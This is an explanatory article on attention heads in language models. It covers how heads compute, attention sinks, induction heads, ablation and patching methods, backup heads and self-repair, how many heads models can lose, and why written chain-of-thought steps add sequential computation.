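# Critical attention heads in language models: how few matter, and what iteration heads do in step-by-step reasoning

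## Attention heads, ablation and chain of thought

An attention head is a small unit inside a language model that carries information from one word of a text to another. Large models contain hundreds or thousands of them. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) switched off five of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Its score on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths problems, fell by about 41 percentage points, while its average on four general tests fell by one. In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer model to solve problems one written step at a time. The model learned an attention circuit for stepping through its input and could reuse it on a different problem.

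### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and a token covers about four characters of English on average, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. The 8B version of Llama 3 has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers.

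Each layer has attention heads followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward network). The heads bring in information from other positions in the text. In the original design, the MLP multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix, sets negative entries to zero and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The MLP processes each position separately, so only the heads move information between tokens.

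Each part adds its output to the vector it receives rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's original vector plus everything the layers so far have added. What a head adds in layer 3 is still there in layer 20 unless another component cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

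### What one head computes

A head has four learned matrices. From the stream vector xᵢ at position i, three of them produce a query qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, a key kᵢ = W_K xᵢ and a value vᵢ = W_V xᵢ. Loosely, the query encodes what a position needs, the key what a position has on offer, and the value what gets passed along if the two match. The weight that position i gives to position j is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) ÷ Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

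where d is the length of the query vector and m runs from 1 to i, because a position can read from itself and from earlier positions but never from later ones. This exponentiate-and-normalise operation is the softmax, and it makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. The head then averages the values with these weights, and the fourth matrix projects the result back to the width of the stream:

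outputᵢ = W_O (aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … + aᵢᵢvᵢ)

The stream at position i becomes xᵢ plus this output, plus the outputs of the other heads in the layer. (The division by √d is there because Vaswani and colleagues suspected that long vectors would give large products, which push the softmax into a region where training barely moves it.)

This example uses a made-up head with d = 4 and a text of three tokens: the usual start-of-text marker, "seven" and "plus". The query at "plus" is (2, 0, 0, 0).

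| Token | Key | Score (query · key ÷ √4) | Weight | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| start marker | (0, 0, 0, 3) | 0 | 0.10 | (0, 0) |
| "seven" | (2.08, 0, 0, 0) | 2.08 | 0.80 | (0, 5) |
| "plus" | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.10 | (2, 0) |

The exponentials of the scores are 1, 8 and 1, so the weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The weighted sum of the values is 0.1 × (0, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 5) + 0.1 × (2, 0) = (0.2, 4.0). Suppose W_O maps this unchanged to two coordinates of the stream that held (1, 1). Adding it gives (1.2, 5.0), and the position of "plus" now carries information about "seven", which the MLP and later layers can use. Because the weights sum to 1, a higher score for "seven" would lower the weights on the other two tokens even if their scores stayed the same.

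Attention heads in the same layer compute independently of one another. Vaswani and colleagues described concatenating the heads' outputs and multiplying the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is equivalent to giving each head its own output matrix and adding the results. Each head's contribution is therefore a separate term in a sum, which makes it easier to study a single head.

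One complication is grouped-query attention, which *GQA* (2023) introduced to save memory. Heads in a group keep separate queries but share one set of keys and values. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads per layer and only 8 sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set.

Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from 0, so L16H21 is head 21 in layer 16, the seventeenth layer. It is one of the heads that matter for arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B, and it tends to attend to the first number in an expression, much like the invented head above.

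### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so it cannot attend to nothing, but it can put its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. If the query in the example were (0, 0, 0, 3), the scores would be 4.5, 0 and 0. The start marker would get 98% of the weight, and the head would add only about (0.02, 0.05) to the stream.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that in the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt goes to the start marker. A token that draws a lot of attention but carries little information is called an attention sink. The paper also examined a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start marker. The start marker has the smallest value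 vector of any token, so the head does almost nothing by default.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the first token is a natural place for a sink because every later token can read from it and it reads from no other token. Barbero and colleagues argue that models need sinks because too much mixing would make the vectors at different positions hard to tell apart. When they changed one word of a prompt in Gemma 7B, for instance "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the model if they had removed the start marker. This fits their account, though a model trained with the marker may also behave oddly without it for other reasons.

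A high attention weight is weak evidence that a head is moving useful information. It is also risky to dismiss a head because its attention pattern looks uninformative. Bair and colleagues found that L0H31 in Llama 3.1 8B attends overwhelmingly to the start marker, yet removing it badly damages the model's ability to write code. They suggest it may help set up the attention sinks that other heads rely on.

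### Induction heads

Induction heads are a well-studied kind of specialised head. Elhage and colleagues found them in small models made only of attention layers, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined them precisely by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head attends back to the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared (prefix matching), and its output makes the model more likely to produce that same token next (copying). For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head raises the probability of "sat".

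This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies some information about each token into the next position, so the position of "sat" also records that "cat" came before it. At the second "cat", the later head forms a query that matches this information and retrieves "sat". A one-layer model has no earlier head to do the copying, and Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

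Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, or looser versions of them, account for most in-context learning, which is the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. They studied 34 transformers over the course of training and removed heads more than 50,000 times. In small attention-only models their evidence is strong and causal, since removing the induction heads greatly reduces in-context learning. For large models with MLPs, they acknowledge that it is mainly correlational. Researchers can identify a mechanism in small models but mostly can't in large ones, a gap that comes up again with the iteration head.

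### Ablation, and what "critical" means

Ablation means removing a component's contribution and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, wrote this as a switch ξ in front of each head:

layer's attention output = ξ₁ · head₁ + ξ₂ · head₂ + …

When every ξ is 1, this is the ordinary model. Setting one ξ to 0 replaces that head's output with zeros. In the example above, the stream at "plus" would stay at (1, 1), and all later computation would use that value. Bair and colleagues score a head by subtracting the model's accuracy on a task without that head from the whole model's accuracy.

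A head whose removal causes a large drop is "critical" only for a particular task, metric and method of ablation. The five maths heads are critical for GSM8K but close to irrelevant for the general tests. Michel and colleagues made a similar point about their own results, which came from specific and rather small test sets. The metric matters because accuracy changes only when an answer flips between right and wrong. The probability of the right answer can fall a long way before that happens, so a head may look harmless on one measure and important on another. The method matters because zeros are a crude substitute for a head's output if the later layers have learned to expect something like (0.2, 4.0). One alternative is to use the head's average output instead.

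Finally, researchers must choose a threshold for calling a head critical. Michel and colleagues tested whether the change in score was statistically significant at the 1% level. Bair and colleagues mostly took the five heads with the largest estimated effect. Two researchers using these standards could report quite different numbers of critical heads for the same model without either making a mistake.

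A large drop in performance after ablation doesn't show that the ablated heads can perform a task alone. When Bair and colleagues kept the heads for a task and ablated most of the others, the model performed poorly, so those heads, though necessary, are not sufficient for the task.

### Why written steps help

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Cabannes and colleagues illustrate it with 8 × 8 × 3. A model that answers immediately might say 210, while one that first writes 8 × 8 = 64 and then 64 × 3 = 192 gets the right answer.

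This can help because results move only upward through the layers during one run of the model. A position in layer 10 can use what layer 9 produced, at its own position or an earlier one, but no result from layer 10 can go back down to layer 9. An L-layer model can therefore do at most L sequential steps, each using the result of the last, before it has to emit a token. A longer prompt adds more to process in parallel but no more sequential steps. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) analyses this unwritten sequential work and finds that in a standard transformer it is confined to the run for a single token and grows with the number of layers. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) applied a related measure to open-weight models. The measure tracks layer count closely, with some exceptions,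 and has grown slowly in recent years.

Some tasks have a running state s, which a fixed rule updates with each new input: sₜ = F(sₜ₋₁, xₜ). Parity is the simplest case. The state starts at 0 and flips at every 1 in a string of 0s and 1s. A model that followed this rule inside a single run would need about one layer per input, so a long enough string would require more layers than any fixed model has. If the model writes s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on as tokens, the next run can take the latest state as input at the first layer and continue from there. The number of sequential steps then depends on how much the model writes.

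Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved this as a theorem in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. A transformer of fixed depth that writes T intermediate tokens can compute anything that a Boolean circuit with T logic gates can compute. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't guarantee that training will find them. Without the chain, the same transformer can compute only what circuits of constant depth can, which is much less. In experiments on composing permutations, squaring a number repeatedly and evaluating circuits, models without a chain needed great depth or failed outright, while models with a chain succeeded once they had a few layers. Parity, which people naturally work out step by step, needed only one layer and no chain, because a model can count all the 1s at once and check whether the total is even.

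A chain of thought might help because of its content or only because it adds tokens. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers to multiply long sequences of elements from a finite group, for example the 60 even rearrangements of five objects, and to write the running product after each one. The models solved every length up to 128, but erasing the chain just before the answer reduced accuracy to chance. The same erasure in open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters reduced accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points on MATH-500 and AIME, two sets of competition-style maths problems. Shuffling the sentences of the chain didn't reduce accuracy, whereas shuffling its individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing the chain. The drops on these benchmarks show how much these particular models depend on their chains, but not that the problems are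 impossible without one, because nobody knows the best score that a single run could reach.

Chain-of-thought prompting gave large gains mainly on maths and symbolic logic in a meta-analysis of 20 benchmarks, reported by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning. Gains in other subjects were much smaller, and sometimes the chain of thought made the answers worse.

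## How researchers measure whether a head matters

Researchers can show that a model depends on the steps it wrote by erasing its chain of thought. To find out which attention heads read those steps, they change the output of one or a few heads and measure how the model's answers change. They can do this in several ways, which can give different results for the same head.

### What to put in a head's place

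Zero ablation, which replaces a head's output with zeros, needs no data and is easy to implement. But later layers may rely on the head's usual output, so a head that adds nearly the same vector to the stream for every text can look more important than the information it carries would justify. For this reason, Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set of texts. The invented head in the previous section added (0.2, 4.0) to the stream at "plus". If its average output were (0.1, 3.0), zero ablation would lower the second coordinate by 4 and mean ablation would lower it by 1.

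Mean ablation can also give later layers a value that the head never produces. If a head outputs either 0 or 10 depending on the text, for example, mean ablation might replace its output with 5. Resample ablation avoids this by using the head's output from a run on another text. But that output carries information about the wrong text, which may push later layers toward a wrong result instead of only removing the head's information.

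Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared these options on the individual numbers that make up heads' outputs. They replaced a random half of these numbers in Mistral 7B, an open model that normally predicts the next token correctly 60% of the time. Accuracy fell to 51% when they used each number's most common value, 50% with its average, 48% with zero and 18–27% with borrowed values. They suggest that every ablation does damage both by removing information and by pushing the model into unfamiliar states. Only the second effect should depend on the replacement. The borrowed values came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, which is harsher than borrowing from a similar prompt.

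The choice between zeros and averages can matter much less when only a few heads are replaced. When Bair and colleagues replaced the output of the five maths heads with averages, the GSM8K score fell by 36 points, compared with 41 when they used zeros.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these methods on one scale. They take pairs of prompts that differ in a single respect, such as a true statement and its false counterpart, and look at one number inside the model. If the experimenter sets this number to v, the dose is

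λ = 2(m − v) ÷ Δ

where m is the midpoint of the number's two natural values and Δ is its value on the counterpart minus its value on the original prompt. At λ = 1 nothing has changed. At λ = 0 the signal that distinguishes the prompts is gone, and at λ = −1 it has flipped. Suppose the number is 6 for the true statement and 2 for the false one, so that m = 4 and Δ = −4. Setting it to zero gives λ = −2, which pushes the model further towards "false" than the false statement itself would. If the average over a dataset is 5, mean ablation gives λ = 0.5 and leaves half the signal in place. Two researchers could both say that they had removed this component, and neither would have removed exactly its signal.

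### Letting later heads look elsewhere

Removing a head can also change where later heads attend. Olsson and colleagues distinguish two procedures. In a "full" ablation, they replace the head's output with zeros and recompute everything after it. In a "pattern-preserving" ablation, they first run the intact model and record every head's attention weights. They then run it again with that head zeroed and make the others reuse the recorded weights. Later heads still receive altered values, but they read from the same positions as before.

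Freezing the attention patterns makes the result easier to interpret. In a model without MLPs, each head then acts linearly, and the ablation subtracts exactly the output terms that involve the missing head. But this method misses a head's effect on where other heads attend. In the induction circuit, the earlier head matters because it changes the later head's keys. With frozen patterns, the later head still attends to the right token after the earlier head is removed, so the earlier head looks nearly useless. A full ablation would reveal its importance but not whether it supplied information or changed where another head attends. Running both ablations separates the two roles.

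### Activation patching

Activation patching copies a component's activation from one run of the model into another. For example, the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". In a second prompt Mary gives the drink, so the answer is "John". A researcher runs the model on both prompts, then repeats the first run with one head's output replaced by that head's output from the second. If the prediction shifts towards "John", the head carries information about who gave the drink. Because the prompts are otherwise identical, the swap leaves the head's contribution to grammar and topic unchanged.

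Patching can miss a head that does the same essential work on both prompts, because the head's output is the same in both and swapping it changes nothing. Patching measures the effect of a difference between two prompts, so choosing a different second prompt can change the result.

Researchers can also copy in the other direction, from the original run into the altered one, to test whether a single head can restore the right answer. The heads that do this best aren't always the ones whose ablation does the most damage. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) applied both tests to a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Among the heads numbered 2 in each layer, ablation did the most damage in layer 0, whereas patching had its largest effect in layer 6. Everything downstream may depend on an early head, even though restoring that head can't repair a run in which other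 parts have already gone wrong.

### A gradient score for every head at once

Ablating heads one at a time requires a separate test of the model for each head. Michel and colleagues proposed a cheaper estimate based on the switches ξ from the previous section. Instead of flipping a switch from 1 to 0, they calculate how fast the model's loss L, a measure of its error, changes as the switch begins to move. If Attₕ(x) is the output of head h on input x, raising ξₕ by a small amount ε adds ε · Attₕ(x) to the layer's attention output, which is the sum over its heads. So by the chain rule

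∂L/∂ξₕ = Attₕ(x)ᵀ · ∂L/∂(attention output)

With every switch at 1, a small change to a head's output has the same effect as the same change to the sum. The last factor therefore equals ∂L/∂Attₕ(x), and the importance score is

Iₕ = E |∂L/∂ξₕ| = E |Attₕ(x)ᵀ · ∂L/∂Attₕ(x)|

where E is the average over the data. For the invented head, with output (0.2, 4.0), suppose the gradient of the loss is (0.5, −0.1). The product is 0.2 × 0.5 − 4.0 × 0.1 = −0.3. Extending that slope in a straight line to ξ = 0 predicts that removing the head will raise the loss by 0.3. On another text the product might be +0.3, and a plain average would then give the head a score of zero. Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial for avoiding such cancellations.

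Researchers can score all the heads together with one forward and one backward pass per batch of data, which takes no more computation than training on that data. Michel and colleagues also got better results when they pruned heads in the order given by these scores rather than by individual ablations.

The score describes only the effect of small changes to the intact model. If a head's output could shrink by half before the loss began to rise, the slope at ξ = 1 would be zero even if removing the head completely raised the loss sharply. The score also uses an absolute value, so a head that reliably does harm can score as highly as one that reliably helps.

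### The cost of searching

Finding the most damaging set of heads is harder than scoring heads one by one, because the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B form about nine trillion different sets of five. Greedy search avoids trying them all. It ablates each head in turn, keeps the most damaging one switched off, and repeats the sweep until five are off. That takes 1,024 × 5 = 5,120 evaluations. With 100 maths problems per evaluation, the model would have to generate 512,000 solutions. A one-shot version stops after the first sweep and takes the top five, which requires 1,024 evaluations.

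Bair and colleagues reduce this to between 100 and 300 evaluations with compressed sensing, a technique for recovering a signal with few large entries from a small number of measurements. Their procedure is:

1. Choose a small set of test questions (100 for GSM8K), a number of runs M and an ablation rate p, typically between 0.01 and 0.05.
2. Build a table Φ with one row per run and one column per head. An entry of 1 means that the head is off in that run. The preferred version balances the columns so that every head is off about equally often.
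3. For each row, zero the marked heads together and record the model's score y.
4. Fit y = b + Φx + noise, where b is the score of the intact model and x holds one unknown effect per head.
5. Take the five heads with the most negative effects and ablate them together to check the result.
6. Repeat with other values of M and p, keep the most damaging setting, and test its heads on the full dataset and on unrelated tasks.

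For GSM8K on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers chose 100 runs with p = 0.02. Each run switched off about 20 heads, and each head was off in about two runs.

A hundred scores can't determine 1,024 unknowns by themselves, because endlessly many values of x would fit them perfectly. The fourth step therefore uses Lasso regression, which minimises

(1/2M) · Σ (y − b − Φx)² + λ · Σ |xⱼ|

The second term penalises the total size of the effects, so the regression sets most of them to zero and keeps the few that best explain the scores. (Here λ is the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the dose above.) In theory, recovering k large effects among N heads takes a number of runs proportional to k · log(N/k), which for five heads among 1,024 is about 27 times a constant.

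The method assumes that only a few heads have a large effect on the task (sparsity) and that the effect of removing several heads is roughly the sum of their separate effects (additivity). It treats any interactions between heads as noise.

In a direct comparison on GSM8K, the methods performed as follows.

| Method | Evaluations | Change on GSM8K (points) | Change on general tests (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
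| Greedy search | 5,120 | −55.4 | −1.3 |
| One-shot greedy | 1,024 | −47.9 | −2.4 |
| Compressed sensing, random masks | 200 | −39.5 | −1.9 |
| Compressed sensing, balanced masks | 100 | −48.4 | −1.1 |

The last row slightly overstates the typical result, which averaged about −41 over three random seeds. With 300 evaluations it reached −52, close to the greedy result.

The method is better at finding a damaging set of heads than at finding the same heads every time. Bair and colleagues compared its lists with the one-shot greedy ranking. With 100 evaluations, it recovered on average half of the top two heads and a third of the top five. With 300, it recovered two thirds of the top two and about half of the top five. They attribute this to two heads, L16H21 and L15H13, accounting for most of the damage, which leaves the remaining places to heads with small and noisy effects. A head's appearance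 in fourth or fifth place is therefore weak evidence that it matters.

### Why effects don't add

The separate effects of removing two heads can add up to less or more than the effect of removing both. Suppose a model scores 80 on a task and 20 without the relevant circuit. Heads A and B might be backups for each other, so that either can do the job, or they might work in series, so that B needs A's output.

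| Heads removed | Score, backup pair | Score, series pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 80 | 80 |
| A only | 80 | 20 |
| B only | 80 | 20 |
| A and B | 20 | 20 |

In the backup pair, each head has a measured effect of 0, but the two together have an effect of 60. In the series pair, each head has an effect of 60, and so do the two together. Adding up the single-head effects gives 0 for the backup pair and 120 for the series pair, but the correct total for both is 60.

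The same table shows the difference between necessity and sufficiency. A head is necessary if the skill fails without it, and sufficient if the skill still works when it is the only head left in the group. Each backup head is sufficient but not necessary, and the reverse is true of each series head. Ablating one head at a time tests only for necessity, so it finds the series pair but misses the backup pair.

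A random-mask regression does only slightly better. If each head is independently off with probability p, and there are enough runs to ignore noise and the Lasso penalty, then A's coefficient is the average score when A is on minus the average score when A is off.

For the backup pair, the score is always 80 when A is on. When A is off, the score is 20 if B is also off, which happens with probability p, and 80 otherwise. That averages 80 − 60p, so the credit is

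80 − (80 − 60p) = 60p

For the series pair, the score is always 20 when A is off. When A is on, it depends on B and averages 80 − 60p. The credit is

(80 − 60p) − 20 = 60(1 − p)

| Ablation rate p | Credit to each backup head | Credit to each series head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 59.4 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 57 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 30 |

At the rates Bair and colleagues use for switching heads off, the estimated effects of backup heads are nearly zero, and the Lasso penalty would probably reduce them to exactly zero. If each head is switched off with probability p = 0.02 in each of 100 runs, there is a 96% chance that A and B are never off in the same run, and then the data contain no evidence that they back each other up. Raising p to 0.5 gives the right total of 60 in both cases, but it makes the two arrangements indistinguishable, and a language model with half its heads off would be too damaged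 to measure.

Greedy search has the same weakness. Both backup heads score zero in the first sweep, so their scores give no basis for choosing either. If the search removed one by chance, the other's score would stand out in the next sweep.

Some methods estimate interactions between heads. Bair and colleagues ran one of them, ProxySPEX, for 500 evaluations on the 96 heads of three layers. It found heads whose removal lowered the GSM8K score by 42 points, about the same drop as their own method found with 300 evaluations across the whole model. They conclude that modelling interactions is unnecessary for their purpose. That seems right if the purpose is to find a few heads whose removal is damaging, but the comparison doesn't show that the other heads do nothing.

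### How models compensate for lost heads

The best-known example of backup heads in a real model comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 144 heads, tested on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Three "name-mover" heads help write the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the model favors the right name by subtracting the wrong name's logit from the right name's. Logits are the raw scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. The difference is normally 2.57. Removing all three name-movers changes it by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups too does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together.

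Gong and colleagues prove that no score computed head by head on the intact model can reliably find such backups, because a perfectly dormant backup and a useless head can have the same activations, the same gradients and zero effect when ablated alone. They instead measure each head's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. In the example above, B's effect grows from 0 to 60 once A is removed.

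The researchers scored each ranking by the probability that it places a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head, so a random ranking would score about 0.5. Single ablation scored 0.60, the best gradient-based method on the intact model scored 0.67, and their own method scored 0.94. However, researchers must know the main heads before they can search for the backups.

Compensation isn't limited to one task or one model. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers during factual recall and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for individual heads in Pythia-1B, an open research model, across a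 million tokens of ordinary text. The model partly compensated for the loss of many individual heads in its later layers.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) traced 39% of the repair in the Mary-and-John task to two "negative" heads rather than to spare copies. These heads normally suppress the name that the name-movers promote. When the name-movers are removed, the negative heads attend to that name less and suppress it less, while the backup heads attend to it more and copy it.

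Ahmad and colleagues argue that such opposition explains self-repair in general, and that nothing switches on when a component fails. They varied the signal in an important component by degrees and measured the contribution E of later components to the right answer. Within the natural range, the contribution followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

A component with a negative γ is a "counterweight", which opposes the main signal in proportion to that signal's strength. Suppose own = 1 and γ = −2. The counterweight contributes −1 in the intact model (λ = 1) and +1 when the signal is gone (λ = 0). If the main component contributed 5, removing it lowers the total by only 3, because the counterweight's contribution rises by 2.

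Of 81 downstream components in four models, 68 followed the line, and 52 of those were counterweights. A backup that activated only after a failure would stay flat and then jump, but the researchers did not see this pattern. They chose the components for their links to words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. In GPT-2's name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line.

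The two accounts are more similar than they seem, because a component with own = 2 and γ = −2 contributes nothing in the intact model and would look like a dormant backup. Under either account, a single ablation measures the ablated head's contribution minus any compensation from the rest of the model.

### Overlap among induction heads

Wang shows how much this can distort the measured importance of even a well-understood group of heads. The study uses only the model's weights to map which heads can pass information to which others. It calculates how well the directions one head writes to match those another reads from, then sorts strongly linked heads into communities. In GPT-2 small, one community of 30 heads contains the five strongest induction heads.

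To test it, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The model can predict the second block only by copying, so the fall in loss from the first block to the second measures its induction ability. The following table gives the share of this ability that mean ablation destroyed. The control is a random set of the same number of heads from outside the community.

| Model | Five induction heads | Community without them | Whole community | Control |
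| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

(Values above 100% mean that the model predicted the copy worse than the original block.)

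In GPT-2 small, the separate effects of the five heads and the other 25 add up to 134%, well above the 95% for the whole community, so the two groups' effects overlap, much like those of the series pair. But splitting the 25 further gives the opposite result. One of them, L4H11, attends to the previous token and supplies the induction heads with input they need. Removing it alone destroys 1.9%, and removing the other 24 destroys 13.5%, but removing all 25 destroys 72.9%, which suggests that L4H11 and the others back each other up. The same 30 heads therefore look redundant or interdependent depending on how they are grouped, and no single percentage measures the five induction heads' share. In GPT-2 medium, ablating only those five would suggest that they hardly matter for induction.

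### Controls

A drop in score means little unless it is compared with the drop from removing random heads. Bair and colleagues removed five random heads from Llama 3.1 8B and found that GSM8K fell by 6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6 between random sets. The 41-point drop from removing the maths heads is far outside that range. On most other tests, removing random heads lowered scores by less than 3 points.

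Random heads should also come from the same layers as the heads under test, because an early head can affect everything after it. This is hard to arrange for very large groups. In Pythia-2.8B, Wang's community contains 443 of the 1,024 heads and more than half the heads in 17 layers, so a layer-matched control had to include 222 of the community's own heads. That control destroyed 90.5% of the induction ability, compared with 2.9% for the control that ignored layers. In GPT-Neo, even random heads from outside the community destroyed most of the ability, so Wang treats that model as a caveat and not as evidence.

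Researchers test the model on unrelated tasks to see whether the damage is specific. Without L1H29, Llama 3.1 8B loses 81 points on maths, but it also loses 38 on general tests, so the damage is not limited to maths. Wang tracked the loss on ordinary text for the same reason. Removing the whole community of heads raised this loss by 0.5 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) in GPT-2 small and by 4.8 in GPT-2 large, where the ablation clearly broke more than copying.

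A score defined as the difference between two measurements can change because either measurement changed, so both need checking. Olsson and colleagues found that removing most heads other than induction heads seemed to improve in-context learning. This is probably because their score compares late tokens with early ones, and a model that has become worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from context. Wang reports both measurements for GPT-2 small. Removing the community left the loss on the first block near 12.5 but raised the loss on the copy from 0.2 to 11.8, so the model had stopped copying.

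It also helps to select heads on one set of questions and test them on another. Choosing the heads whose removal does the most damage, out of 1,024 tested on 100 questions, favours heads that ranked high partly by chance, and the damage will usually shrink on new questions. Choosing a model by the size of its effect has the same problem. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) tested whether induction heads worsen the match between a model's predictions and human reading times. They removed heads one at a time, with the attention of all the others frozen. In one small Pythia model, removing the strongest induction heads improved the match to one set of reading times. The results were mixed across other models, stages of training and reading data, and they concluded that specific heads were not the cause.

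## How many heads a whole model can lose

The number of heads that matter individually doesn't tell us how many a model can lose at once. If 100 heads formed 50 backup pairs, like the pair in the previous section, and each pair supported one skill, removing any single head would do no damage, but removing both heads in a pair would destroy a skill. The model could therefore lose at most 50 of these heads, one from each pair, without losing a skill.

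### Translation models and BERT

Michel and colleagues measured both quantities in two models in 2019. The first translated English into French. Its encoder, which reads the source sentence, had 96 self-attention heads, and its decoder, which writes the translation, had another 96. A third set of 96 heads let the decoder read from the encoder. The second model was BERT, a Google model with 144 heads, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

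They first zeroed each of the 96 encoder heads, one at a time. Only eight removals significantly changed the BLEU score, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one, and four of them raised it. The intact model scored 36.05, and the largest drop from losing one head was 0.53. At the 1% significance level, 96 tests would produce about one false positive, so one of the eight changes may be due to chance.

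They then removed heads from across the whole model, 10% at a time, starting with those that had the lowest gradient scores. Quality held up until they had removed about 20% of the heads in the translation model and about 40% in BERT (about 58 heads in each), then fell sharply.

Michel and colleagues could also cut any one of BERT's 12 layers down to a single head without a significant loss. Doing this to all 12 layers at once would remove 132 heads, or 92%, far more than BERT could lose. In the translation model, one head was enough in about half the layers. The largest loss was 13.56 BLEU points, from keeping only the best head in the last layer where the decoder reads from the encoder.

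Surplus heads seem to develop during training. After one or two passes through the training data, a smaller German-to-English model lost quality in proportion to the number of heads removed. From the tenth pass on, it kept 85–90% of its BLEU score with up to 40% of its heads removed.

### How retraining changes the count

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed a much larger share of heads because they let the model adjust as heads disappeared. They took a trained English-to-Russian model, multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, and continued training with

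loss = translation loss + λ · Σ P(gate is not zero)

The gates vary randomly during this training, and the model learns each gate's probability of being zero. A larger λ closes more gates. By the end, nearly every gate was fully open or fully closed, so the researchers could either keep or delete each head.

They first put gates only on the encoder's 48 heads and kept the decoder's weights fixed, so that the decoder couldn't take over the encoder's work. On WMT, a standard translation dataset, they removed 38 of the 48 heads and lost 0.15 BLEU points. On film subtitles, which have much shorter sentences, they removed 44 and lost 0.25. They then put gates on all 144 heads in the model. For comparison, they trained new models from scratch with the same number of heads in each layer as the pruned ones.

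| Data | Heads left | BLEU, pruned model | BLEU, trained from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WMT | 144 (all) | 29.6 | – |
| WMT | 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| WMT | 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| WMT | 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |
| Subtitles | 144 (all) | 32.4 | – |
| Subtitles | 28 | 32.27 | 31.84 |

With retraining, the remaining heads can take over the work of those removed. Voita and colleagues found that when few heads were left, some that had attended to neighbouring words also began to track grammatical relations. Their count therefore shows how many heads are enough after retraining, which may be far fewer than the original model used. The two 2019 studies also used models of different sizes and different language pairs, so retraining may not explain the whole difference between their results.

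The models trained from scratch did slightly worse every time, so heads that a trained model doesn't need may still be useful during training.

### Larger models with frozen weights

Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, pruned OPT-66B, an open model from Meta with 4,608 heads, without retraining it. They ranked the heads by gradient score and removed them 10% at a time, starting with the lowest. Average accuracy on 14 language tests hardly changed until they had removed about 70% of the heads (roughly 3,200). The limit may be higher, because they didn't recalculate the scores as they removed heads.

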